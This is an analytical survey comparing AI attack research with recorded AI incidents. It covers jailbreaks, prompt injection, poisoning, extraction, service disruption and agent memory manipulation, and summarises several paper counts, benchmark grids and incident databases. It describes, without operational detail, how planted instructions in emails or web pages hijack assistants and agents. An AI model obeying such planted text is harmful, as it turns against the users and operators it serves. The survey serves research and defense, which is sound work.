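# What academic attack research studies, what causes AI security incidents, and where the two diverge

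## Attack research, AI incidents and what counts as a blind spot

Attack research is the part of AI security that looks for ways to make AI systems malfunction, leak information or work against the people who use them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) distinguishes it from defense research, which tries to fix the weaknesses that attack papers expose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 papers in the field on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024.

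An AI incident is a recorded event in which a deployed AI system caused or nearly caused harm, with or without an attacker. The attacks studied in papers may not resemble these incidents. A blind spot is a threat that gets much less study than its likely harm warrants. To find one, an analyst has to sort papers and incidents into the same categories and compare them, and could make mistakes at either step.

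### Attack classes

An attack class is a group of attacks that share a goal and a mechanism. The oldest in the modern literature is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model produces the wrong output. For instance, researchers have made an image classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting black and white stickers on it.

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce output that its developer trained it to refuse, for example by asking a chatbot to play a character who has no rules. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The model follows instructions placed in material it reads, such as an email telling an office assistant to forward other messages to a stranger. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that a website's owner, a contributor or an outside attacker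 can plant such text on a web page. Many papers call this form "indirect" and use "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user types the overriding instruction.

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to shift its spam classifier, hoping that later malicious mail would get through. Around the same time, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, after users corrupted it in less than 24 hours.

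Model extraction means copying a model, or part of what it can do, by querying it. A customer of a paid prediction service could send it many inputs, collect the answers and train a rival model on them. Developers legitimately use much the same technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, distinguishes the two by intent and authorization. An outside observer of the queries may therefore be unable to tell extraction from distillation.

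Membership inference is finding out whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a bank trained a model on loan defaults, confirming that a person's record was in the training set reveals that the person defaulted. The simplest method is to check the model's error on the record. Training reduces error on the records it uses, so an unusually small error suggests that the record was one of them.

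Service disruption makes an AI system slow, costly or unavailable. Google's threat analysts found a web page that sent AI readers to a second page whose text never stopped loading.

The remaining class concerns AI agents, models that take actions through tools over several steps and often keep a memory. Long-horizon manipulation steers an agent over many steps or sessions, so no single step has to look harmful. For example, a supplier might use a dozen ordinary emails to get a purchasing agent to store a false note about agreed prices, then profit when the agent places an order weeks later.

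The classes differ in what an attacker must be able to reach. The table draws on Vassilev and colleagues and on Kiribuchi and colleagues.

| Attack class | Access that suffices | What further access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Control of the labels, which reduces the number of altered samples needed |
| Adversarial example | Inputs only, often fewer than 1,000 queries | Model internals, from which an attacker can calculate a very small effective change |
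| Jailbreak | Inputs only | Model internals, for an automated search whose results may also work on other models |
| Prompt injection | A document, page or message that the model will read | Model internals, for automated tuning of the wording |
| Model extraction | Inputs only, in large numbers | The hardware, whose electromagnetic emissions can give parameters away |
| Membership inference | Inputs only | Similar data, for training imitation models that sharpen the guess |
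| Service disruption | Inputs, or material that the model will read | Training data, for a lasting loss of accuracy |

Long-horizon manipulation needs no special access. Ordinary conversation with the agent, or control of something it reads, is enough if the attacker has time.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In Vassilev and colleagues' scheme, the attacker may want to interrupt a service, make a system produce wrong results, obtain private information or, with generative models, get around restrictions on use. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", which means knowing everything about the model including its training data, to "black-box", which means knowing little or nothing about it and working through the normal interface. The attacker's abilities include changing training data, altering the model or its source code,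 and sending queries.

Two attacks in the same class can have almost nothing in common as threats. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a service that checked the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits in several US states, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification. The attackers wanted money. They needed no knowledge of the model and could wear a mask, hold up someone else's picture or play a deepfake video. In a typical white-box paper on image recognition, the attacker has the model's parameters and searches for the smallest change to the pixels that alters the model's answer. Vassilev and colleagues classify both attacks as evasion, a broader category that includes adversarial examples.

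The white-box assumption is reasonable because it lets researchers test a system against the worst case, and a defense that survives the worst case should also survive weaker attackers of the same sort. But a defense against tiny pixel changes would not obviously help against a man who wears a wig to fool the system, so a paper's threat model often matters more than its class in judging whether the work addresses a real danger.

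### From image classifiers to agents

*Wild Patterns* (2017) names a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues as the first in the field, though many believe the field began in 2014. Dalvi's group, and Lowd and Meek soon after, showed that small changes to an email could get it past the simple classifiers in spam filters.

The modern wave of attack research began in December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change could make a deep neural network misclassify an image. They found the change by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same altered image also fooled a second network trained on different data, so an attacker might prepare an image on one model and use it against another. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that simple linear classifiers have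 the same weakness and introduced a much faster method that needs only one calculation step. Testing image classifiers took few resources, the results were easy to measure, and the literature grew fast. By early 2025, other works had cited the 2013 paper more than 18,000 times, according to Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. Researchers also proposed defenses, but one team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another bypassed 13 published defenses.

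Language models opened the next phase of attack research in 2022. According to the survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), Perez and Ribeiro described two ways a user's text could attack a model that was following a developer's hidden instructions. Goal hijacking overrides those instructions, and prompt leaking extracts them. In other experiments that year, adding a sentence to the text being classified was enough to make GPT-3 and three older language models return a label the experimenters chose. Jailbreaks became a research topic of their own after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave the general public access to a model trained to refuse certain requests. Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, with no separate channel to mark which parts are commands. Databases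 had the same flaw decades earlier, when text typed into a web form could run as a database command.

Agents made attacks potentially more serious from about 2024, because a hijacked agent can act as well as write. Researchers built test environments such as AgentDojo, which measures how often instructions in tool output divert an agent from its task. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still described security research on agents as "in its early stages". *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack that year on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which it presents as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection in a production language-model system. The attack used a single email, and the victim did not have to click on anything. More recent work, such as the taxonomy in *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), deals with manipulation that persists in an agent's memory.

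### Where papers appear and where incidents end up

The four most prestigious security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR also publish many attack papers, and many are posted on arXiv before any conference has accepted them. Reviews that organize the existing work on a topic, which security conferences label SoK for "systematization of knowledge", are a convenient place to start.

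Incident records are more scattered. Volunteers maintain the AI Incident Database, a public repository of AI failures. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares 320 of its entries, all involving a group of 47 AI vendors, with 359 AI security and safety papers from the four conferences. It is one of the few works to compare incidents with research.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives an identifier to every publicly disclosed software flaw, including EchoLeak. A CVE entry documents that a flaw existed, whether or not anyone exploited it outside a laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security experts, explains that flaws in models also fit this format badly. Fixing one may require expensive retraining or be impossible, and if the owner retrains the model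 continually, a flaw can disappear or return without anyone intending it.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attack techniques, links each technique to documented cases. Researchers produced many of these cases. Vassilev and colleagues note that the catalog's evasion attacks on malware detectors did not result in attacks in the wild, so an analyst who counts them as incidents counts research twice. Companies also publish threat reports on what their own analysts have seen, and they decide what to look for and what to release.

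### The research-to-incident ratio

The research share of an attack class is the percentage of papers that belong to it, and its incident share the percentage of recorded incidents. Dividing one by the other gives the research-to-incident ratio:

research-to-incident ratio = research share ÷ incident share

Suppose one class accounts for 60% of papers and 10% of incidents, and another accounts for 2% of papers and 20% of incidents. Their ratios are 6 and 0.1. A ratio of 1 means that a class has equal shares of papers and incidents. A very low ratio, like the second, suggests where to look for a blind spot.

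The ratio can't be calculated for a threat with no recorded incidents, because that would mean dividing by zero, and a threat that nobody studies or records drops out of the comparison entirely. Long-horizon manipulation is particularly likely to be missed this way, since a victim who sees only harmless steps has nothing to report. The ratio also gives a prank and a ruinous theft the same weight, although the definition of a blind spot depends on likely harm.

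The score is also unstable when a class has few incidents. A class with 10% of papers and two of 100 incidents scores 5. One more reported incident would lower the score to about 3.4, and one fewer would raise it to almost 10.

The ratios also depend on which incidents are counted in the total. Incident databases include accidents that involve no attacker. If these make up half of all entries, including them halves the incident share of every attack class and doubles every ratio. The ranking of the classes stays the same, because it depends only on the number of papers per incident in each class. Comparing the classes' ratios with one another is therefore safer than comparing any of them with 1.

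How attacks are divided into classes can change their ranking. For example, if jailbreaks account for 30% of papers and 5% of incidents, their ratio of paper share to incident share is 6. If prompt injection accounts for 10% of papers and 20% of incidents, its ratio is 0.5, and it looks neglected. An analyst who merges the two classes gets 40% of papers and 25% of incidents, a ratio of 1.6, and prompt injection no longer looks neglected. Such a merger is realistic, since Kiribuchi and colleagues observe that the two terms often refer to the same attack and use "prompt injection" for both.

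### Why papers and incidents diverge

A lopsided ratio can have at least three causes: researchers have studied the wrong threats, they are ahead of the attackers, or the count is wrong.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that research effort has been misdirected. A decade into the field's work on adversarial examples, they found no documented case of a malicious actor using gradient-based ones, which an attacker calculates from a model's internals, to cause harm in a production system. Attackers who wanted to fool a camera wore masks instead. Good defenses are an unlikely explanation for the lack of incidents, since many proposed defenses failed against stronger attacks and the sturdier ones tend to reduce accuracy. A stronger objection to the argument is that attacks may have gone unnoticed, because an image altered too slightly for the eye to see leaves a victim little to report. Lukošiūtė and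 Swanda also grant that researchers may work out of curiosity, in which case a lack of incidents doesn't mean they failed at what they set out to do.

Research may instead be ahead of attackers, which is partly its purpose. The experts whose views Musser and colleagues summarize said in 2022 that attacks on AI had mostly occurred in research settings, and they expected more wherever attackers could gain money or strategic advantage. Google's analysts later searched for planted instructions in a public web archive with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Few of the instructions were meant to steal data, and those few were crude. The analysts saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The instructions they classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is consistent with attackers slowly catching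 up, but four months of growth in a small category is weak evidence of a trend.

Counting errors can create the appearance of either pattern. Google's first searches returned mostly false positives, many of them research papers and blog posts about prompt injection, and the archive leaves out most social media. Musser and colleagues describe deep uncertainty about what counts as an attack, since sunglasses can defeat face recognition whether or not the wearer intends it. An analyst who counts any deliberate evasion of a model would record the ID.me attempts as 80,000 incidents in a heavily studied field, while one who counts only gradient-based adversarial examples would record none.

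Tracking the ratio of papers to incidents for a class of attack over time helps distinguish early research from misdirected effort. The ratio falls as incidents come in if attackers are catching up, and stays high if the effort was misdirected. Prompt injection took about three years to go from the first papers in 2022 to a working exploit against a widely sold product, while gradient-based adversarial examples had no documented malicious use in production after more than ten. Researchers can detect a counting error without waiting, because the ratio changes when they sort the same papers and incidents under different definitions.

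## What the papers study

Calculating a research-to-incident ratio requires a count of papers, and analysts have published several since 2022. In all of them, a few kinds of attack dominate. Their share depends on which papers the analyst collects and what counts as one attack.

### Counts before language models

Musser and colleagues summarized the views of experts who met in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. The experts noted that, by some counts, adversarial machine learning made up less than 1% of academic AI research, and that this literature focused heavily on adversarial examples. Much of it assumed that an attacker could change individual pixels in the image a system receives. The experts worried that more likely threats were getting too little attention.

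The same year, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) screened all 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences had published from 2019 to 2021 for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They picked out 131 candidates from session headings, titles and abstracts, then removed 43 as off topic, including papers on federated learning, in which many devices train one model together. Two of the team independently read each of the remaining 88 papers and answered 12 questions about it. The 88 papers are 5.7% of the total, so the subject made up a much larger share of security research than of AI research as a whole.

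Sorting their list by year and main type of attack gives these counts:

| Main type of attack | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 13 | 13 | 20 | 46 |
| Data poisoning | 4 | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Membership inference | 4 | 5 | 7 | 16 |
| Model extraction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| All papers | 23 | 24 | 41 | 88 |

Evasion, which includes adversarial examples, accounts for 52% of the papers, though its share fell from 57% in 2019 to 49% in 2021. Poisoning papers rose from four to 11. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that a 2020 study encouraged this growth by reporting that companies were particularly worried about poisoning. The numbers are too small to confirm this, but if the suspicion is correct, evidence from outside academia can change what researchers work on within a year or so.

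Of the 88 papers, 78 dealt only with deep learning, although commercial filters also use simpler methods. About 63% of the papers ran tests on images, and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion, where machine-learning filters face criminals. About 80% attacked a model by itself, without the preprocessing and extra filters that surround a model in a product. A similar proportion attacked models that the researchers had built for the purpose.

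Only three papers gave the cost of an attack in money. One listed prices for the light projectors it used to fool an object detector, starting at a few hundred dollars. The other two calculated the cost of their queries to commercial prediction services, which came to a few dollars. None of the papers measured the attacker's working time. Criminals tend to choose the cheapest method that works, so without an estimate of labor it is hard to tell whether anyone would use an attack.

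About half of the papers released their code, and the share rose from 25% in 2019 to 65% in 2021. Over the same period, before researchers took up language models, the share that used images fell from more than 75% to 50% as work moved to audio, graphs and games.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that over 7,700 of the works that had cited Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper by early 2025, or roughly 43%, concerned adversarial examples in image classification. They searched Google Scholar for the phrases "adversarial examples" and "image classification." Such a search includes papers that mention both phrases in passing and misses those that write "image recognition" instead, so the figure is only a rough guide.

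### A count of 932 papers on language models

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 932 arXiv papers from early 2023 to April 2026, taken from the Promptfoo LLM Security Database, an index of weaknesses in language models. The team, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, covered six to 18 times as many papers as comparable reviews by having a language model do most of the reading. The count includes only attacks on a finished model in use, so it leaves out data poisoning and backdoors (hidden behaviors that an attacker plants during training).

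The process had three steps. First, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro listed every specific attack discussed in each paper. For each attack, it recorded a description, an example and whether the paper introduced the attack or cited it from earlier work. The team instructed it to exclude defenses, measurements and umbrella terms such as "adversarial attacks". This produced 6,366 mentions in 863 papers. The other 69 papers contained no attacks that met these criteria.

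Next, the team merged different names for the same attack, partly by using more than 50 groups of synonyms it had compiled by hand. This reduced the mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks. Finally, Gemini matched nearly all of these to types in a taxonomy of 507 attack types that the team had designed. The team dropped 161 that fitted no type, many of which turned out not to be attacks.

An expert checked a sample of Gemini's output by rereading 13 papers. All 76 attacks Gemini had extracted from them were real, but it had missed nine others. All nine were little known, though the papers described them in as much detail as famous attacks that Gemini had extracted from the same paragraph. The count therefore somewhat overrepresents famous attacks.

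The classifications are harder to judge. Human review of a sample of 200 attacks found 92% classified correctly, but that figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. When two experts separately checked 115 attacks, one accepted about 92% of Gemini's classifications and the other about 72%. The stricter expert usually wanted a more specific entry in the same branch of the taxonomy. When Iyer and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, classify the same 200 attacks, it agreed with Gemini on the attacker's aim in 94.5% of cases but on the exact entry in only 63%. The broad totals are therefore much more reliable than the count for any single entry.

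### How the unit of counting changes the shares

Jailbreaks appear in 712 of the papers, prompt injection in 192, information disclosure in 55 and service disruption in 49. Information disclosure covers the theft of training data, hidden instructions or details of the model, so it includes membership inference and model extraction.

These figures count every paper that discusses an attack, even if it only cites the attack or uses it for comparison. A paper about prompt injection that tests a jailbreak as a baseline counts toward the jailbreak total. The number of papers mainly about jailbreaks must therefore be lower than 712.

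The table below converts the totals into shares. It includes a fifth class, decoding manipulation, in which an attacker, often with access to the model's internals, interferes with how the model generates its output. The last column adds up to more than 100% because one paper can discuss several classes.

| Class | Taxonomy entries | Mentions | Distinct attacks | Attacks presented as new | Papers that discuss the class |
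|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 73.5% | 78.4% | 72.3% | 70.1% | 82.5% |
| Prompt injection | 10.9% | 12.9% | 14.3% | 16.5% | 22.2% |
| Information disclosure | 8.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Service disruption | 6.0% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| Decoding manipulation | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

Jailbreaks have by far the largest share in every column. The shares of the smaller classes depend more on which unit is counted. Information disclosure makes up 8.1% of taxonomy entries but 2.8% of mentions, so counting mentions instead of entries would cut its research-to-incident ratio by almost two thirds.

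Taxonomy entries are the weakest of these measures. They show how many varieties of an attack exist, and the team wrote 106 of the 507 entries itself for attack types that no paper in the collection mentioned. Counting mentions favors famous attacks because later papers cite them repeatedly. Counting the attacks that papers present as new probably comes closest to measuring what researchers chose to work on, but it leaves out papers that only test existing attacks and relies on each paper's claim that its attack is new.

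Of the 316 jailbreak entries, 36 concern agents that take unauthorized actions, and another analyst might classify many of those as prompt injection. Moving all 36 would lower the jailbreak share of entries from 73% to 65% and raise the prompt injection share from 11% to 19%.

Attacks are also hard to count because papers use different names for the same one. The most frequently mentioned attack in the collection, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), is a 2023 method that automatically searches for a string of characters that gets a model to comply with a request. It appears under 29 names in 376 papers. Another method, AutoDAN, appears under 11 names in 259 papers. An analyst who counted names would record 40 attacks where there are two. The error would be largest in the busiest parts of the field and would make the literature look more concentrated than it is.

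Merging too many techniques into one entry causes the opposite error, because a count of entries then understates the variety of work in that area. Sixty of the taxonomy's entries each cover ten or more distinct techniques, and one entry, for altered images, covers 126. Counting papers avoids both problems, though someone still has to decide what each paper is about.

Researchers used terms inconsistently before language models as well. Among the conference papers from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found one in which a "white-box" attacker had full knowledge of the training data and another in which a "white-box" attacker had no access to it. Some "black-box" attackers had no data resembling the target's, while others already had models trained for the same task. Sorting papers by these labels would group together attackers with very different abilities.

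### The shift toward agents

Iyer and colleagues also sorted the attacks by the attacker's goal. Safety bypass, their term for attacks that seek prohibited output, fell from 92% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026. Attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%. Attacks that steal information or disrupt service rose from about 3% to about 10% combined.

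The number of attacks grew for all four aims, so researchers added new topics while continuing to work on jailbreaks. Part of the change is probably because there were few agents to hijack in 2023. The early figure is also based on only 42 papers, compared with 259 for the first months of 2026.

The proportion of attacks presented as new is weaker evidence of a shift. In the papers, 34% of the service disruption attacks mentioned were presented as new, compared with 22% of jailbreaks. Iyer and colleagues take this as a sign that research on service disruption, the smaller field, is expanding rapidly. But a paper on a little-studied subject has few earlier attacks to cite, and that alone would raise the proportion presented as new.

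### What the benchmarks test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models, attacks or defenses. If no benchmark includes a type of attack, a developer can report good results on every benchmark and still be vulnerable to that attack. To find such gaps, Iyer and colleagues built a grid of four attack aims and six attack techniques. They defined each technique by the safeguard it gets around. For instance, persuasion gets around the training that teaches a model to refuse, and disguised text gets around a filter on what users type.

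They then worked out which cells three widely used benchmarks cover. HarmBench applies 18 attack methods to 510 prohibited behaviors. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents with planted instructions, using 1,054 and 629 cases respectively. The numbers in the grid below are taxonomy entries.

| Attacker's aim | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images or audio | Planted instructions | Model internals |
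|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited output | 78, partly tested | 108, tested | 125, tested | 53, partly tested | 0 | 13 |
| Control of the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, tested | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, tested | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or four if the partly tested ones don't count. Three other benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, contain only jailbreaks and add no new cells. None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption.

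One reason is that these benchmarks grade what a model writes. An attack called OverThink made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, while their answers stayed correct. A benchmark based only on the answer would record no harm, although the operator would pay for the extra computation. Another attack, ThinkTrap, reduced a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. A benchmark would have to record tokens, delays and costs to detect attacks like these.

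The finding that six of 24 cells, or 25%, have been tested is less informative than it looks, because it treats every cell as equally important. The tested cells contain about 80% of the taxonomy's entries. Iyer and colleagues fairly reject the 80% figure because entries reflect research attention more than danger, but equal weights don't measure danger either. For example, one of the untested cells would require an attacker to have access to the internals of somebody else's working agent, which few attackers have.

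A zero in the grid can also be misleading. The taxonomy has no entries for planted instructions that steal private information, such as an email that tells an AI office assistant to forward messages to a stranger, yet both InjecAgent and AgentDojo test for this. The zero is probably due to the team's sorting rules, which count an attack as hijacking whenever the model takes an action.

The paper also overstates how separate the benchmarks are. It describes the three main ones as having no overlap, but its grid puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, and only HarmBench shares no cell with the others.

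The finding about service disruption applies only to the six benchmarks in the audit, and others may fill part of the gap. For example, the paper cites but doesn't audit BenchOverflow (2026), which measures how ordinary prompts can lead models to produce excessively long output.

### Papers missing from the count

Promptfoo doesn't publish rules for what its database includes, so Iyer and colleagues compared it with the references in an independent survey of agent security. The survey cited 26 arXiv papers on attacks within the database's scope, and the database had eight of them, or 31%. Because the sample is so small, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

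The taxonomy included all the techniques in the 18 missing papers, because other papers in the collection had cited them. This suggests that the taxonomy is a fairly complete list of known attacks, but the paper counts still leave out those 18 papers.

If a database favors well-studied topics, for example by collecting jailbreak papers more completely than others, then neglected topics have a larger share of the real literature than of the database. Iyer and colleagues wrongly argue that this bias would mean the neglected topics are even more neglected than their figures suggest.

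In an extreme case, the database would have every paper that discusses jailbreaks but only 31% of those that discuss prompt injection or service disruption. The true totals would then be 712 papers for jailbreaks, about 620 for prompt injection and about 160 for service disruption. Prompt injection would have nearly as many papers as jailbreaks, but service disruption would still have less than a quarter as many. The evidence that researchers neglect service disruption is therefore stronger than the evidence that they neglect prompt injection.

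The scope of a collection can also make a topic look neglected. Membership inference and model extraction were the main subject of 24 of the 88 conference papers from 2019 to 2021, or 27%. In the newer collection, only 6% of papers discuss information disclosure, the class that contains both. Some researchers may have changed topics, but the newer collection is an index of language-model weaknesses, so it would also miss privacy research on other kinds of models. An analyst who compared it with incidents involving all kinds of AI would underestimate how much privacy research exists.

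### Reviews of attacks on agents

Two reviews from later in 2026 focus on agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) screened 186 sources published up to July 2026, kept 98, and extracted 284 distinct attacks, which it sorted into eight classes by mechanism.

| Class | Share of papers | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 38.8% | 20.1% |
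| Tools and their interfaces | 21.4% | 24.6% |
| Poisoned memory or reference material | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Add-on skills and the software supply chain | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| Backdoors | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Communication between agents | 12.2% | 6.3% |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 10.2% | 8.5% |
| Goals, tasks and planning | 4.1% | 3.9% |

More papers study prompt injection than any other type of attack, but attacks on tools are the largest category by number of distinct attacks. This is because the average paper on tools contributed more than three attacks, compared with one and a half for the average paper on prompt injection.

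The shares of papers are more dependable than figures based on counting attacks, because the two expert coders disagreed about what counts as one attack. Before they compared notes, they had listed 280 and 251 attacks. Of the 367 distinct records, only 164 appeared on both lists. They agreed more often on the type of attack, choosing the same class for 79% of the records that could be compared.

The fairly even spread across classes partly reflects how Truong-Le and colleagues searched. They ran separate searches for poisoned memory, communication between agents, supply chains and several other topics, so each was bound to be represented. They also warn that their percentages describe the literature, not how common the attacks are in practice. Only four of the 98 sources cover the smallest class, attacks on goals and planning. This class is the closest to long-horizon manipulation because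 it includes redirecting a task through steps that each look valid.

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on agent jailbreaks up to August 2026, narrowing 271 candidates to 116 distinct attacks. They count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets around an explicit safety policy. The review therefore includes an email that makes an agent do something its policy prohibits, but not one that diverts the agent to a different permitted task.

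Reviews can therefore put the same attack in different classes. Mia and colleagues classify MINJA, which plants misleading records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, as a jailbreak, while Iyer and colleagues classify it as a prompt injection. Iyer and colleagues also classify AgentPoison, which corrupts the reference material an agent consults, as a prompt injection, but Truong-Le and colleagues classify it as memory poisoning. Adding up the totals from these reviews would count some attacks twice, under different classes.

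The newer counts show that the concentration on jailbreaks is easing. Safety bypass fell from 92% to 74%, which may understate the change because the 18 papers missing from the collection came from a survey of agent security. But attacks aimed at prohibited output still made up about three quarters of the total in early 2026. The two agent reviews can't show how much further the shift has gone, because neither compares jailbreaks with the rest of the field. Truong-Le and colleagues exclude attacks whose only result is undesirable text, while Mia and colleagues cover only jailbreaks.

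## Incident records set beside papers and expert rankings

Piao, Li and Woods compared papers with incidents in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of how AI companies handle reports of flaws. They consider the comparison less precise than the rest of the study, partly because it relies on other people's lists of papers and incidents.

### Security papers and the AI Incident Database

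The team started with the 1,130 incidents that the AI Incident Database had recorded by the end of 2024 and kept the 320 they could link to the companies in their study. To represent academic research, they used a public list of AI security papers from the four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024.

The study gives two sample sizes because its initial 359 papers included some about using AI to detect attacks, using AI to find software flaws, or usability. Removing these left 260, the number in the abstract. The shares of papers below presumably refer to those 260, since the removed papers wouldn't fit any category of attack on AI.

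| Sample | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Adversarial attacks and instruction tuning | over 64% |
| Papers | Model extraction and inversion | about 25% |
| Incidents | Discrimination and toxicity | 26% |
| Incidents | System failures and limitations | 25% |
| Incidents | Misinformation | 15% |
| Incidents | Compromised privacy | 11% |

Inversion means reconstructing training data from a model's outputs. "Instruction tuning" here seems to cover jailbreaks and prompt injection, though the term usually means training a model to follow instructions.

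Almost 90% of the papers concern deliberate technical attacks. Two thirds of the incidents involve discrimination, toxic content, malfunctions or misinformation, and many of those had no attacker. This difference doesn't show that security researchers chose the wrong attacks, because much of the research on discrimination appears at other conferences, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge. A sample from security conferences would contain little of it however much existed.

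A fairer comparison would use only incidents in which someone attacked an AI system, but there were few of them. Such attacks and "lack of capability or robustness" together made up 29% of the incidents. In the database's more recent figures, lack of capability or robustness accounts for 253 of the 261 incidents in the system failures category. If the proportion was similar among the 320, attacks on AI systems made up about 5%, or roughly 15 incidents, which is too few to divide among several attack classes.

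The team gives two inconsistent figures for harmful content, 41% and 47% of incidents. The 41% figure is the sum of the discrimination and misinformation categories. The 47% figure covers only toxic content and false information, which are subcategories of those two, so it shouldn't be larger, and the 41% figure is safer to cite.

Keeping only incidents linked to known AI companies also changed the mix, because it excluded cases such as voice-cloning fraud committed with an unidentified tool. Malicious use of AI makes up 29% of incidents in the database's more recent figures but at most 23% of the 320, because the four categories in the table already account for 77%.

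Recorded incidents grew much faster than conference papers, though Piao and colleagues describe both as growing sharply. They also report that 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers date from 2023 and 2024. The papers cover only five years, so those two years would hold 40% of them even if output had been steady. With steady output, they would hold only about 14% of the incidents, which go back to 2011.

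### A ratio from published figures

Model extraction and inversion account for about 25% of the papers, and compromised privacy accounts for 11% of the incidents, a research-to-incident ratio of 2.3.

The categories don't match well, though. Compromised privacy includes accidental leaks but excludes model theft, which belongs with attacks on AI systems. The broader category of privacy and security contains both categories. It accounts for 76 of the 988 incidents that the AI Incident Database has sorted this way, or 7.7%. Using that figure raises the ratio to 3.3.

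The next step is to remove incidents without an attacker. The database labels 416 of the 988 incidents as intentional, 560 as unintentional and 12 as neither. It gives separate totals for intent and category, so it doesn't show how many of the 76 were intentional. If all 76 were, they would make up 18% of the intentional incidents and the ratio would be 1.4. If only ten were, the ratio would be 10.4.

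Many of the remaining incidents are not attacks on AI either. In a deepfake scam, for example, the criminal uses AI to deceive a person. The database has 283 incidents of malicious use, and if all of them were intentional, removing them leaves 133. The last column of the table shows the ratio after this second step.

| Intentional privacy and security incidents | Ratio among all 416 intentional incidents | Ratio after removing malicious use |
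|---|---|---|
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 38 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 3.3 |

This class gets anywhere from less than half its share of research to ten times its share, depending on assumptions that can't be checked against the published figures. Removing accidents can raise its ratio of research to incidents, because the class itself includes accidents. Reading 76 incident reports could narrow the range considerably.

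They would also have to decide what counts as an attacker. The database defines an intentional outcome as one that someone expected while pursuing a goal, so a company that knowingly collects data without consent could get the same label as a thief.

A language model assigns the labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool in which the model summarizes and classifies each incident, then rates its severity in a separate step. For the severity rating, the model receives only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. In spot checks, about 20% of the severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points. An analyst could use such ratings to weight incidents by harm instead of counting them equally, though the errors are still large.

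According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which tracks the same database, the proportion of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share. About half of all recorded incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. Excluding accidents from the records therefore makes less difference in recent years than in early ones, and excluding malicious use makes more.

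### The OWASP ranking and 6,639 records

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes a ranked list of the ten most important risks to software built on language models. For the 2026 edition, about 29 practitioners scored the importance of 20 candidate risks. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) checked the ranking against public records. Both help lead the OWASP project that produces the list, so they have a stake in the result.

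The incident dataset contains 7,714 records, of which 6,639 have usable labels. About 95% of the labelled records (6,297) came from three databases of software flaws: CVE, GitHub's advisory database and the Open Source Vulnerabilities database. These records are counted as incidents, but they are notices of flaws rather than attacks. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a collection of AI harms and controversies written up mostly as news summaries.

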